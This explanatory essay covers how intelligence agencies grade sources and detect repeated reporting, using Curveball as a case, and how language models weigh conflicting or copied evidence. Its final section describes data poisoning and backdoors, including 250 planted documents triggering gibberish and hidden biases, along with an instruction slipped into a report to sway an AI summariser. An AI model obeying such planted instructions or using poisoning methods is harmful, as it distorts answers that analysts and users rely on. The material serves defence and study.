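The officer who takes in a report assigns both grades. The analyst who reads it has often never met the informant and sees only "B2" beside the text. Under doctrine, officers should judge the two scales independently. If an officer gives a report a 2 only because it came from a B source, the analyst sees two good marks that rest on one piece of evidence. With separate grades, an officer can also record that a trusted informant has contradicted everything else on file (A5), or that others have confirmed a known liar's story (E1).

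### Grading one tip

Suppose a militia allied with a foreign army has made 20 reports of roadblocks and flooded roads over the past year, all of them correct. It now reports that a rival militia has joined the insurgents and is keeping rockets in a disused mill. Both militias claim a nearby river crossing. A drone finds trucks and armed men at the mill, and nobody else has reported anything.

The militia's record supports an A, though an officer who knows about the river crossing might have doubts and choose C. The number is harder to choose. An officer who thinks the drone footage fits the tip will give the tip a 2. But the footage would look much the same if the men were not insurgents. An officer who realises this has no other information about the accusation and should choose 4 or 6. Icard points out that the official descriptions of 4 and 6 are hard to tell apart.

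One officer could therefore send the tip on as A2 and another as C4. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains how likely a report with each pair of grades was to be true. Their average answer was 86% for A2 and 42% for C4.

The analyst can't learn about the river crossing from either grade. An informant could get a C because he has a quarrel with the accused or because he often misjudges distances. The same grade also applies to the militia's next report, about a flooded road, even though the militia has no reason to lie about the road.

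### How officers use the code

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace published a study of the grades that American officers had given during field exercises. The two grades matched in 608 of 695 pairs (87%), as in A1, B2 or C3, according to Icard. B2 alone accounted for 518. More than half of the 36 possible pairs never appeared, including A5 and E1.

Matching grades can be right, because reliable informants tend to send accurate reports. Samet adds that when nothing else is known, the source's record is the best guide to whether a report is true. But under the code, a report from a usually reliable source should be graded B6 when there is nothing to compare it with, and no officer in the exercises used that grade. Some of the 518 reports marked B2 may have had no support beyond the informant's reputation, and a reader could not have told which.

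In a follow-up study that Samet describes, officers on an intelligence course gave grades that differed from the official answer about 15% of the time for reliability and about 49% for credibility. A flow chart that led them through the decision did not help.

Samet's captains were finishing an intelligence course, and 21 of the 37 had already used the scales at work. When Samet gave them one grade and asked them to guess the other, only 10 treated the two as independent, while the other 27 expected them to match. The table shows the captains' average estimate of how likely a report was to be true for each pair of grades.

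| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 96% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| **2** | 86% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| **3** | 74% | 67% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| **4** | 55% | 48% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| **5** | 38% | 31% | 25% | 19% | 14% |

A one-step drop in the credibility number lowered the captains' estimates of how likely a report was to be true about as much as a two-step drop in the reliability letter. They thought a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) was about twice as likely to be true as an improbable report from a completely reliable one (A5).

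The captains varied widely around these averages. They largely agreed on the order of the grades, but "possibly true" meant 40% to one of them and 80% to another, and "fairly reliable" had the same range. An analyst can therefore misunderstand a grade that an officer chose carefully.

### What 249 people made of A5 and E1

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw pairs of grades without any report attached. They rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with those grades would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

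The analysts rated E1 as slightly more likely to be accurate than A5, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They rated A5 as more trustworthy, even though the question was about the information and not its source. Their ratings of how informative the two were and how likely they were to use them did not differ significantly. The members of the public also rated A5 as more trustworthy, but their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly.

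Samet's captains saw a much larger gap between the two. One possible reason is that they judged a specific claim, that the enemy would attack a camp, while the 2025 participants judged grades in the abstract. The label for grade 1 also changed from "confirmed by other sources" in 1975 to "completely credible" in the later study, and the newer label doesn't imply that anyone else has backed up the report.

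Only the analysts' ratings of accuracy consistently predicted whether they would use a piece of information. This is mildly reassuring, since an informant's good reputation affected ratings of trustworthiness most. But the participants never had to decide whether to act on a report.

Kelly and colleagues also describe an inconsistency in Samet's results. The captains first chose which of two reports was more likely to be true, and later gave each pair of grades a probability. In about a third of the comparisons, the two probabilities were equal or contradicted the earlier choice. Samet's paper does not give this figure.

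In 2023, three of the 2025 study's four researchers and another colleague had reported that people read matching grades more consistently. Analysts who rated the same pair twice gave closer answers for A1 or E5 than for A5 or E1. This may be weaker evidence against sending mixed grades than it seemed, because the formula for measuring inconsistency tended to give lower scores when the two answers were near either end of the scale. Matching grades such as A1 and E5 get extreme answers, so they could look more consistent because of the formula alone.

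The 2025 study used a formula that penalizes extreme answers slightly more, and the advantage of matching grades disappeared. Among the analysts, A1 and E5 now had the largest errors, and partly mismatched pairs such as A3 had the smallest. The researchers applied the new formula to the 2023 data and again found no advantage for matching grades.

This does not show that matching grades are harder to read, because the new formula may favour moderate answers. A fairer test compares pairs that all attract middling answers. In the 2023 data, people were significantly more consistent about C3, a matching pair, than about E1, but the difference between C3 and A5 was not significant. It is still unclear which kind of grade is harder to read, and there is no good evidence that officers should avoid mixed grades for the reader's sake.

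### The patient deceiver

The militia's 20 correct reports look like strong evidence. Suppose the officer began with no idea how accurate it was and treated every accuracy rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The chance that the next report is right is then

(correct reports + 1) ÷ (all reports + 2)

For 20 correct reports out of 20, this is 21 ÷ 22, or about 95%.

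Applying the formula means assuming that the next report is like the earlier ones. But the militia had nothing to gain by lying about flooded roads, whereas a lie about the mill could win it a river crossing. Its record shows that it can observe accurately and pass on what it sees, but includes no case in which telling the truth would have hurt its interests.

A perfect record can be a reason for suspicion. Suppose that nine in ten informants are honest and right 95% of the time, while one in ten is a patient deceiver who sends only carefully checked facts until a lie is worthwhile. An honest informant has a 36% chance of getting 20 reports out of 20 right, while the deceiver is certain to. After 20 correct reports, the probability that an informant is a deceiver has risen from 10% to about 24%. If honest informants are right 99% of the time, it rises only to 12%. A long record screens out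 careless informants and clumsy liars, but not someone who is building a reputation to make one lie believable.

The source's score also falls only slightly when the lie is discovered. With 20 correct reports out of 21, the formula gives 21 ÷ 23, or 91%, which still fits the description of a B source. The formula counts all errors equally, so a false report that may have caused an air strike lowers the score no more than a mistake about a flooded road.

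### Where an officer can record a motive

Neither scale records motive separately. The definitions of the letter grades mention trustworthiness, so an officer may lower the letter because the source has a feud, but a reader can't learn the reason from the grade.

Guidance on written reports is more helpful. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American analysts, lists a source's motivation and possible bias among the factors an analyst can describe. According to *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, an article by the software vendor Babel Street, a newer US standard for citing publicly available material requires a "source descriptor" for every source. The descriptor is a short written account of anything that affects the source's quality or credibility.

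The officer could mention the river crossing in such a description. This would be more informative than any letter grade but easier to lose, like the warnings about Mohammed Basardah at Guantánamo. A separate field such as "Does the source gain if we act on this?" would be harder to overlook, and an officer could answer it without deciding whether the source was lying.

### The British police scheme

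British police forces use a simpler scheme known as 3×5×2. An officer grades the source as reliable, untested or not reliable. The five grades for the information mostly concern how the source knows it:

- A: the source knows it directly.
- B: the source knows it indirectly, but there is corroboration.
- C: the source knows it indirectly.
- D: nobody has established how the source knows it.
- E: the officer suspects that it is false.

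The last part of the scheme is a choice of two codes that govern sharing.

The police scheme requires the officer to ask how the informant knows, which ICE's tip form did not do. The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, also lists motive as a possible reason to grade a source as not reliable. But the patient deceiver would still get good grades. The militia has a good record, and if it says its own scouts saw the rockets, the tip could receive the top grade on both scales, even though the officer has only the militia's word that the scouts were there.

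### Separate records for separate stakes

Samet suggested giving the same source different reliability ratings for different categories of information. An army could extend this by rating an informant separately on reports in which he has a stake and reports in which he has none. The table applies the earlier formula to the militia.

| Record | Correct reports | Chance that the next one is right |
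|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20 of 20 | 95% |
| The rival militia, before the tip | 0 of 0 | 50% |
| The rival militia, after one exposed lie | 0 of 1 | 33% |
| Everything together, after the lie | 20 of 21 | 91% |

The 50% only reflects ignorance, but it is a better starting point for the tip about the mill than the 95% the militia earned by reporting on roads. If each subject has its own record, one exposed lie also lowers the militia's rating on that subject more than it would lower a combined rating.

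The most useful entries would be reports that went against the informant's interest. If the militia had once admitted that its own men were smuggling weapons, that would be better evidence of honesty than another accurate report about a road. A deceiver could make such an admission too, but he would have to give something up.

The drawback is that each record contains few reports. An informant may accuse a rival only once, which leaves the army with no earlier accusations to judge it by. The army could pool reports from many informants and check how often accusations between rival armed groups have proved true. Officers would then have to find out what happened in each case and recognise the informant's stake, which is difficult if the informant hides it.

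### A number instead of two grades

Samet's main proposal was to replace the two grades on a report with a single probability that it is true, based on all available information, including the source's record. The army would still keep that record separately. Of the 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale.

Numbers would remove confusion about what words such as "probable" mean. In a study that Icard cites, officers' interpretations of that word ranged from 10% to 99%. Icard takes such results as evidence that numbers would also produce inconsistency between officers, but the study measured how people translate a word into a number, so it is evidence against using the word. Samet gives a better reason for caution, which is that officers may not be able to assign accurate probabilities. About 70% of the reports they rate at 70% should turn out to be true, and achieving this takes training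 and feedback.

A single number also combines the source's reliability with the claim's plausibility, so a reader can't separate them. A rating of 60% might describe a trusted source with a surprising claim or a doubtful source with a plausible one. An analyst who later learns about the river crossing can't correct the 60% unless he knows how much of it came from the militia's reputation. He might also count the militia's record twice, if he sees that it is an A source and raises a number that already includes that record.

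An officer who sends only a probability has already assumed a base rate, and the smuggler example showed how much the probability depends on it. If the officer also sent the likelihood ratio, the analyst could replace that base rate with a better one.

### Icard's formal procedure

Icard keeps both scales but gives rules for combining them. The officer first grades the report's credibility, then raises or lowers that grade according to the source's reliability. An A source raises it by three places, B by two and C by one. D lowers it by one place and E by two, while F leaves it unchanged. The result cannot go above 1 or below 5. If the credibility grade was 6, the result depends only on the letter, so A6 becomes 1 and B6 becomes 2.

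Under the procedure, every officer combines the same grades in the same way, unlike Samet's captains. But the results help the patient deceiver. If the officer grades the mill tip A6 because nothing supports or contradicts the accusation, the combined grade is 1, the grade for a confirmed report. If other evidence contradicts the tip and the officer grades it A5, the combined grade is still 2, or "probably true".

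Icard wants credibility to be the main consideration and reliability only an adjustment, in line with the experiments, but an adjustment of up to three places on a five-place scale is large. The procedure turns A5 into 2 and E1 into 3, so it ranks A5 higher. Samet's captains ranked E1 higher, and so did the analysts in the 2025 study when they rated accuracy. Icard acknowledges that the size of the adjustments may seem somewhat arbitrary. An army could use smaller adjustments and forbid any result of 1 without independent confirmation.

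Icard also describes a scheme that sorts messages by whether the content is true, false or indeterminate and whether the source is honest, dishonest or imprecise. It separates lies from honest mistakes, omissions and half-truths, so it comes closer to recording intent than the Admiralty Code does. But an officer who already knew whether the militia was honest and whether its tip was true would not need to grade the tip. Icard also ranks the nine resulting types, placing a false message from an honest source above a true message from a dishonest one. That order may be sensible for deciding whom to trust, but a commander choosing a target would rather have the true message.

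### Why record grades at all

Grading makes an officer record a judgement before the outcome is known, so others can check it later. Suppose an army has stored 400 reports marked B2 and eventually learns the truth about 150 of them, of which 90 were right. That is 60%, well below the 81% that Samet's captains assumed for B2. The army could then warn its analysts or retrain its officers. Without written grades, Baker and colleagues could not have discovered that officers overwhelmingly chose B2.

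An auditor could also compare officers to find those who give everyone the same grade, or compare an informant's accusations with his other reports. The second comparison would expose the militia's pattern only if the militia had lied more than once.

A low letter grade for reliability beside each of Basardah's statements would have shown readers of other detainees' files that interrogators doubted him, even if it didn't explain why. A two-character grade is also easier to preserve in an automated summary than a paragraph of caveats, although a language model may ignore it.

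These benefits depend on officers assigning grades, and in the 1968 exercises fewer than half of the reports had any. An audit can also mislead if the reports that are eventually confirmed or refuted are not typical of the rest. Armies investigate some claims much more thoroughly than others, and an air strike on the mill might leave little evidence of who had been using it.

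## Telling independent confirmation from repetition

Under the Admiralty Code, a report should be graded 1, or "confirmed", only when independent sources support it. People who agree with each other are not independent sources if they all heard the story from one man. Their reports then have a common root, the single original observation or claim that all of them come from.

Suppose that one shopkeeper in 100 stores weapons for insurgents, so the odds that a given shopkeeper does are 1 to 99. Five informants accuse the same man, and each accusation is four times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. If the informants made separate observations, each accusation multiplies the odds by 4. The odds rise to 1,024 to 99, a probability of guilt of about 91%. If four of the informants are repeating what the fifth told them, the five accusations together multiply the odds by only 4. The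 odds are then 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%.

Analysts rarely know for certain which calculation applies, and even a small chance of copying greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose each informant has a 40% chance of accusing a guilty man and a 10% chance of accusing an innocent one. Five independent informants would all accuse the same innocent man once in 100,000 cases, but five who repeat one person's claim would do so once in ten. If just 1% of groups of five are repeating a single claim, those groups produce about 100 unanimous false accusations for every one that arises by coincidence. The five reports then have a combined likelihood ratio of about 14 instead of 1,024, and the probability that the shopkeeper is guilty is 12%.

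Reports can also be partly dependent. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. A footnote in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) adds that two different newspapers relying on one news agency's report would be better evidence than two copies of the same newspaper, but not as good as two newspapers that had each done their own reporting.

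Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide. In their model, a source forms a view that may be wrong and then issues three reports, each of which may garble that view. Each report is right 65% of the time. The last column below applies their figures to a claim judged 50% likely before any reports arrive.

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Three agreeing reports are worth | Probability that the claim is true |
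|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

A moderate correlation removes most of the benefit of extra reports. The same is true of numerical estimates, such as how many fighters are in a village. If the errors are normally distributed and have a correlation of ρ, *k* estimates are equivalent to *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, five estimates are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 3.4.

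### Curveball

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told policymakers with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. The change came mainly from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who described germ factories on trucks. Investigators found no such factories after the 2003 invasion. President George W. Bush appointed a commission to examine the failure, and its report was published in 2005.

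German intelligence officers questioned Curveball and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, a US military agency that collects information from human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the agency sent out almost 100 reports from him. The Germans refused to let American intelligence officers question him, saying he would not talk to Americans. Defense HUMINT did not try to check his honesty because it considered itself only a "conduit" and left that job to the analysts. The analysts could judge whether his story was plausible, but not whether he had been in a position to know it.

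Three other people seemed to confirm his account, with one report each. One was an asylum seeker who later retracted his statement. Another had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that opposed Saddam Hussein, and US officials had declared him a fabricator in May 2002. American agencies never identified the third. The October estimate nevertheless attributed the claim about mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". Policymakers couldn't tell that one man had supplied about 100 of the 103 reports.

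Analysts had also confirmed some of what Curveball said. Buildings stood where he said they did, and American contractors found that his design for a mobile factory would work. A CIA officer objected that the buildings showed only that he had been there, not that he knew of any weapons work. A trained engineer could have invented a workable design, so both findings were almost as likely if his story was false as if it was true.

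After the invasion, troops found two trailers that the CIA took for the mobile factories. Curveball looked at photographs and said that some components resembled those he had described. The trailers were supposed to corroborate his account, but their identification now relied partly on his word. The investigators later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

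Warnings about him began early, as the table shows.

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American who met him noticed a hangover and excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none | He told CIA officials informally, and put it in an email on 4 February 2003 |
| Early 2001 | His handlers called him "out of control" and couldn't find him | The CIA did not tell analysts at other agencies |
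| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route the trucks supposedly took | Analysts suggested that Iraq had put it up to deceive them |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators | The service still believed much of his story, and so did the CIA's analysts |
| Autumn 2002 | A representative of his handlers' service told a CIA division chief that he might be a fabricator | The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal" |
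| December 2002 | A CIA officer argued that nobody should rely on him | A summary of the meeting played down her doubts |

The division chief later explained that he had assumed there were other sources and could not imagine that the case rested on Curveball. People who doubt a source have less reason to press their objections if they believe that others have confirmed the story.

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile factories to the UN Security Council. The division chief said he had warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, and Tenet's deputy. Tenet denied that the division chief had mentioned Curveball to him, and the deputy did not remember any warning. The commission could not settle who was right. It found that criticism of Curveball became milder as it was passed up the CIA and written down, and no evidence that anyone had told Powell about the doubts.

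Curveball's claims about biological weapons also affected judgments about chemical weapons. Some analysts had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a chemical weapons programme, but they changed their minds because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons would probably hide chemical ones too. A policymaker who read both assessments might have thought that each made the other more credible, although both relied on Curveball's claims.

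In March 2004, CIA officers finally questioned Curveball themselves, and he couldn't explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of the factories. The CIA suspected that he had lied to gain permanent asylum. One of its officers had noticed that he was more cooperative when he needed help settling in his new country. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam.

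German officials told reporters for the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* (2005) that Curveball's information was often vague and mostly second-hand, and that they had made clear they could not verify it. The commission had interviewed neither these officials nor Curveball. But by the time the officials spoke to the reporters, they had an interest in blaming the Americans, and the commission described Curveball's reports as detailed and technical.

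### Tracing reports to a common root

Analysts check whether reports share a source by tracing each one back, asking who saw the event, who told whom, and when. They can then draw the answers as a family tree and count original observations instead of reports. If informants won't say how they know something, or no longer remember, analysts have to look for signs of a shared source in the reports themselves.

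Shared mistakes are especially useful for detecting copying. Honest witnesses will agree about a meeting's correct date whether or not they have spoken to each other. But suppose one witness in 50 would give a particular wrong date. Two independent witnesses would both give it once in 2,500 times, whereas a witness and somebody who copied him would both give it once in 50. The shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 50. Identical unusual phrases also suggest repetition, as do reports that all arrive just after a broadcast.

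Agencies that protect their informants often withhold facts that analysts need. At the time of the Iraq estimate, a reader of several CIA reports usually couldn't tell whether they came from one person or several. Source descriptions could be nearly useless. One called a former ambassador "a contact with excellent access who does not have an established reporting record". There were good reasons for the secrecy. CIA officers believed that the family Curveball had left in Iraq would be killed if his identity came out, and foreign services feared that the Americans would leak.

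The problem gets worse when allied intelligence services share reports. Suppose an informant sells the same story to services in two countries. Each passes it to the other without naming him, so both believe an ally has confirmed it. The commission warned of this circular reporting and thought sharing among Western services was one reason those services had agreed so widely about Iraq.

Giving every informant a permanent random number would reduce the conflict between secrecy and tracing. A reader who saw the same number on 100 reports would know that they came from one person, without learning who it was. Allied services would need a shared register or a secure way to match their informants. However, an enemy who obtained many reports with the same number could combine their details to identify the informant. The numbers would also not show when two informants were repeating a rumour they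 had heard from the same person.

Agencies also need to trace a discredited report forward to every assessment that used it. When Defense HUMINT declared the Iraqi National Congress source a fabricator, it did not recall his report or attach the warning to it, and analysts began using the report again two months later. Similarly, when statements from the eight prison informants at Guantánamo were used in other men's files, those files seldom mentioned the doubts about the informants. An agency could find all the affected assessments if it recorded which reports each one relied on, but in 2005 the US agencies still had no electronic system that did this.

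AI search tools make similar mistakes with public information. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All the answers had passed an automatic check for correctness, but 33.2% cited several web pages that traced back to the same original source. The researchers then trained a small model to judge the evidence behind answers, including whether the cited pages were independent. Its overall grade was exactly right in 83.9% of test cases. The model could help staff find doubtful citations, but it makes too many errors to certify independence on its own.

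Citations may also misidentify where a model got a claim. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) changed a fact in the documents given to a model and checked whether its answer changed too. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could have carried a citation came from the model's training, not from the documents. A standard automatic check did no better than chance at detecting these cases. An analyst who follows such a citation will find the claim in the document, even though the model didn't get it from there.

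### What changes a model's choice

A language model may be able to identify the more reliable source and still give that reliability little weight when it combines conflicting reports. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 short fictional cases. In one case, two sources disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. Checks had confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports and four of the other's eight.

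The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which location the evidence supported. They then swapped the two records and left everything else the same. They measured the effect as the change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose a given answer. The score is 100 if the model always sides with the source with the better record and 0 if the swap makes no difference.

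The researchers measured the effect of independence in a similar way. Two messages either reported two original observations or both passed on the same one. In the main test, they also varied the sources' records and the quality of the evidence, and averaged the results. A separate control changed only whether the second messenger had an observation of his own. The table covers six of the stronger models and the 300 most tightly controlled cases. The results for all 500 cases are similar.

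| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence, main test | Effect of independence, separate control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 20.0 |

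GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, two OpenAI models, both identified the better source every time. Swapping the records changed GPT-6 Sol's choice in every case but hardly affected GPT-5.4's. If nothing else distinguishes two claims, a model that has to choose should always follow the better record, so GPT-6 Sol's behavior is easier to defend. But relying on records this much would also make the model more vulnerable to a patient deceiver, such as the militia that sent 20 accurate reports about roads before accusing its rival.

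The 0.7 for GPT-6 Sol is weak evidence that the model ignored independence, because the sources' records nearly determined its choices in the main test. Giving both sources good records instead of poor ones changed those choices by 94.3 points, so independence could have moved the average by at most about 6 points. In the separate control, independence moved the model's choices by 42.3 points. How sensitive the model appears to independence therefore depends on what else is in the file.

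The control also measured how much repetition alone swayed the models. When one messenger repeated his report and a second messenger then passed on the same observation, Claude Opus 4.7 became 27 points more likely to accept the claim, although it had no new evidence. Replacing the copied observation with an independent one added another 27 points. For GPT-5.4, the copies added 4 points and the independent observation added 75, which is close to what an analyst would want. GPT-6 Sol became 24 points less likely to accept a claim when it was repeated. This response might help against a crude campaign of copied tips, but it could also let someone discredit a true report by sending it again.

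### Telling a model how to weigh reports

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change how three Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, used the evidence. They restated the relevant facts, then arranged them in a ledger by source, and finally added a rule. Under the rule, the models were to consider each source's record, the quality and timing of the evidence, and whether reports were independent. They were not to treat repeated reports of the same evidence as independent confirmation. The table shows the effects in percentage points for the two larger models across all 500 cases.

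| Model and change | Original text | Facts restated | Ledger | Ledger and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B: records swapped | 1.0 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B: second messenger, same observation | 6.6 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B: second messenger, new observation | 59.4 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B: records swapped | 4.6 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B: second messenger, same observation | 15.6 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 17.4 |
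| Qwen3.6-27B: second messenger, new observation | 28.6 | 14.8 | 25.4 | 44.8 |

The rule greatly increased the influence of the sources' records and of new observations. But both larger models still gave weight to a second messenger who had nothing new to report, which the rule prohibited. Restating the facts without the rule made new observations less influential. The smallest of the three models barely responded to the sources' records under any of these conditions, although the rule made it more sensitive to new observations.

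A simpler instruction, to count each source only once, can make answers worse. Shao and colleagues gave it to four models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 cases where a source's three reports had independent errors. Their answers had been almost exactly right without the instruction, but with it they discarded real evidence and typically missed the correct probability by about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule in only 165 of the 744 cases, yet its answers improved slightly. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made answers worse when the errors were independent and better when the reports were exact copies. An agency would therefore have to test an instruction on the model it uses, with reports whose origins it already knows.

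### Repetition against reputation

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied what happens when a less trusted source repeats itself. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's profession. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, and measured how much this changed the probability the model gave to each answer. Models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the 13 ranked both agencies and newspapers above both private people and social media users.

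The researchers then showed the social media user's table twice and the government's table once. Every model now favoured the social media user's claim. The average shift was 30 points when the same user appeared above both copies and 34 when two different users did. When the researchers named both users above a single table, the shift was only 6. The models were therefore responding mainly to the repeated text, not to the number of people behind it. An informant who pasted the same accusation into two tips might have influenced these models almost as much as two people who agreed.

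Asking the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore their original ranking of sources. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answer when a table was repeated as it had given without the repetition. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% in a comparison between a government source and no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training carried over to kinds of sources it had not included, but the tests used exact copies, so they don't show how well it would work if a deceiver reworded each copy.

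Developers released these 13 models in 2024 and early 2025, and the largest has 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current systems. The experiment also didn't let the models reason step by step. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), most models gave much less weight to exact repetitions, and Zhang and colleagues found that newer models differed widely in their responses. There is no good reason to assume that every current model has this weakness, or that a particular one is free of it.

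### Combining many tips

Suppose eight web tips accuse a restaurant owner of employing people illegally. Three come from the same internet address. Four use the same odd phrase as a post that appeared in a neighbourhood group the day before. The last is from a former cook who describes what she saw. An LLM that summarised each tip separately would produce eight accusations. If the prior odds that the accusation is true were 1 to 99 and each tip had a likelihood ratio of 4, an analyst who treated all eight as independent would put the probability at 99.8%. But the tips appear to have at most three origins, which gives a probability of at most 39%. If the cook also wrote the post, there are at most two origins, and the probability is at most 14%.

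An LLM could help find these connections, because it can compare wording across far more tips than a person can read. But wording will become a less reliable sign of a common source, because informants can use LLMs too. One person can ask a chatbot to write eight versions of an accusation in different styles, and eight honest witnesses who use the same chatbot may end up with similar phrases. Internet addresses and phone numbers also give some evidence, though one person can use several devices and a household can share one connection.

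The experiments suggest dividing the work between the model and ordinary software. The stronger models were very good at identifying which source had the better record, but differed greatly in how they used that fact. A model could list who claims to have seen what and which tips seem related, and the software could then do the arithmetic under rules the agency had chosen and tested. An analyst would see "eight tips, two or three likely origins" and could open the originals. If one origin later proved false, the software could flag every summary that had used it.

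This division leaves open how to find each message's origin. Zhang and colleagues told the models which original record each message came from, but real informants may not know where their information originated, or may lie about it. Someone passing on gossip can write that he saw the event himself. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, models gave a text more or less weight depending on its stated origin, even though nothing in the text authenticated the claim.

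### The missing motive

The largest gap in these experiments is that none of the sources stands to gain from the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues' sources have good or poor records but no reason to lie about the binder, and Schuster and colleagues' government agencies have no policy to defend. The experiments therefore can't show whether a model would trust an accurate source less when the source stood to profit, or more when the source reported something against its own interest.

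An AI summary may also hide a source's interest that was clear in the original. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a company that compares its own products with others and publishes accurate specifications. The information may be useful, but a summary that presents the company as an independent source misleads the reader. The article proposes checking each page before the model writes its answer, then accepting the page, adding context to it, excluding it or sending it for review. It did not test whether this produced better answers.

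Even perfect tracing can fail when informants share a motive, because people can tell separate lies for the same reason. In the example of the five informants and the shopkeeper, suppose that one shopkeeper in 20, guilty or innocent, is in a dispute with all five, and that each of them then accuses him 80% of the time whatever he has done. Otherwise, each informant still accuses a guilty man 40% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. Each informant decides on his own whether to accuse and what to say, so the reports have no common root.

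A single accusation now raises the probability of guilt from 1% to about 3%, but five raise it to only 1.6%, because almost every innocent man whom all five informants accuse is in a dispute with them. If an analyst asks about disputes and learns that there isn't one, the probability given all five accusations is again 91%. If there is one, the accusations are not evidence of guilt, and the probability returns to 1%.

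## What data-poisoning research shows about false entries

An informant can influence an AI system without sending it a report, by planting false or manipulated entries in the data that the system learns from or consults. Researchers call this data poisoning. If the army used AI to sort its intelligence, the militia that accused its rival of keeping rockets in a disused mill could put a false entry in any of four places.

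| Place | What the militia might do | Who gets a distorted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Publish web pages that call the rival insurgents | Everyone who uses the model |
| Human ratings used in training | Give high ratings to answers that say so | Everyone who uses the updated model |
| Documents consulted when answering | Upload an altered database of local attacks | Anyone whose question leads the system to that database |
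| The report itself | Add a line telling the model to mark the tip as urgent | Anyone who relies on the summary of that tip |

False training data and ratings change the model, and the army may have to retrain it to undo the damage. An altered database or a hidden instruction does not change the model, so removing the document responsible stops any further effect.

### How many planted documents it takes

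A large language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents an attacker must plant stays nearly constant as the collection grows. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which becomes impractical with larger collections. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each collection. The documents taught a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. When the trigger appeared, the model produced gibberish.

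The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest model needed no more of them than the smallest, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, or about one part in 600,000. The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers poisoned the much smaller datasets that developers use later to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

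The same rule may not hold for behaviours more complex than producing gibberish. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden bias towards a country, a religion or a politician. Their method worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered rather than the number. A larger archive might therefore dilute some kinds of poison, but an army can't rely on this.

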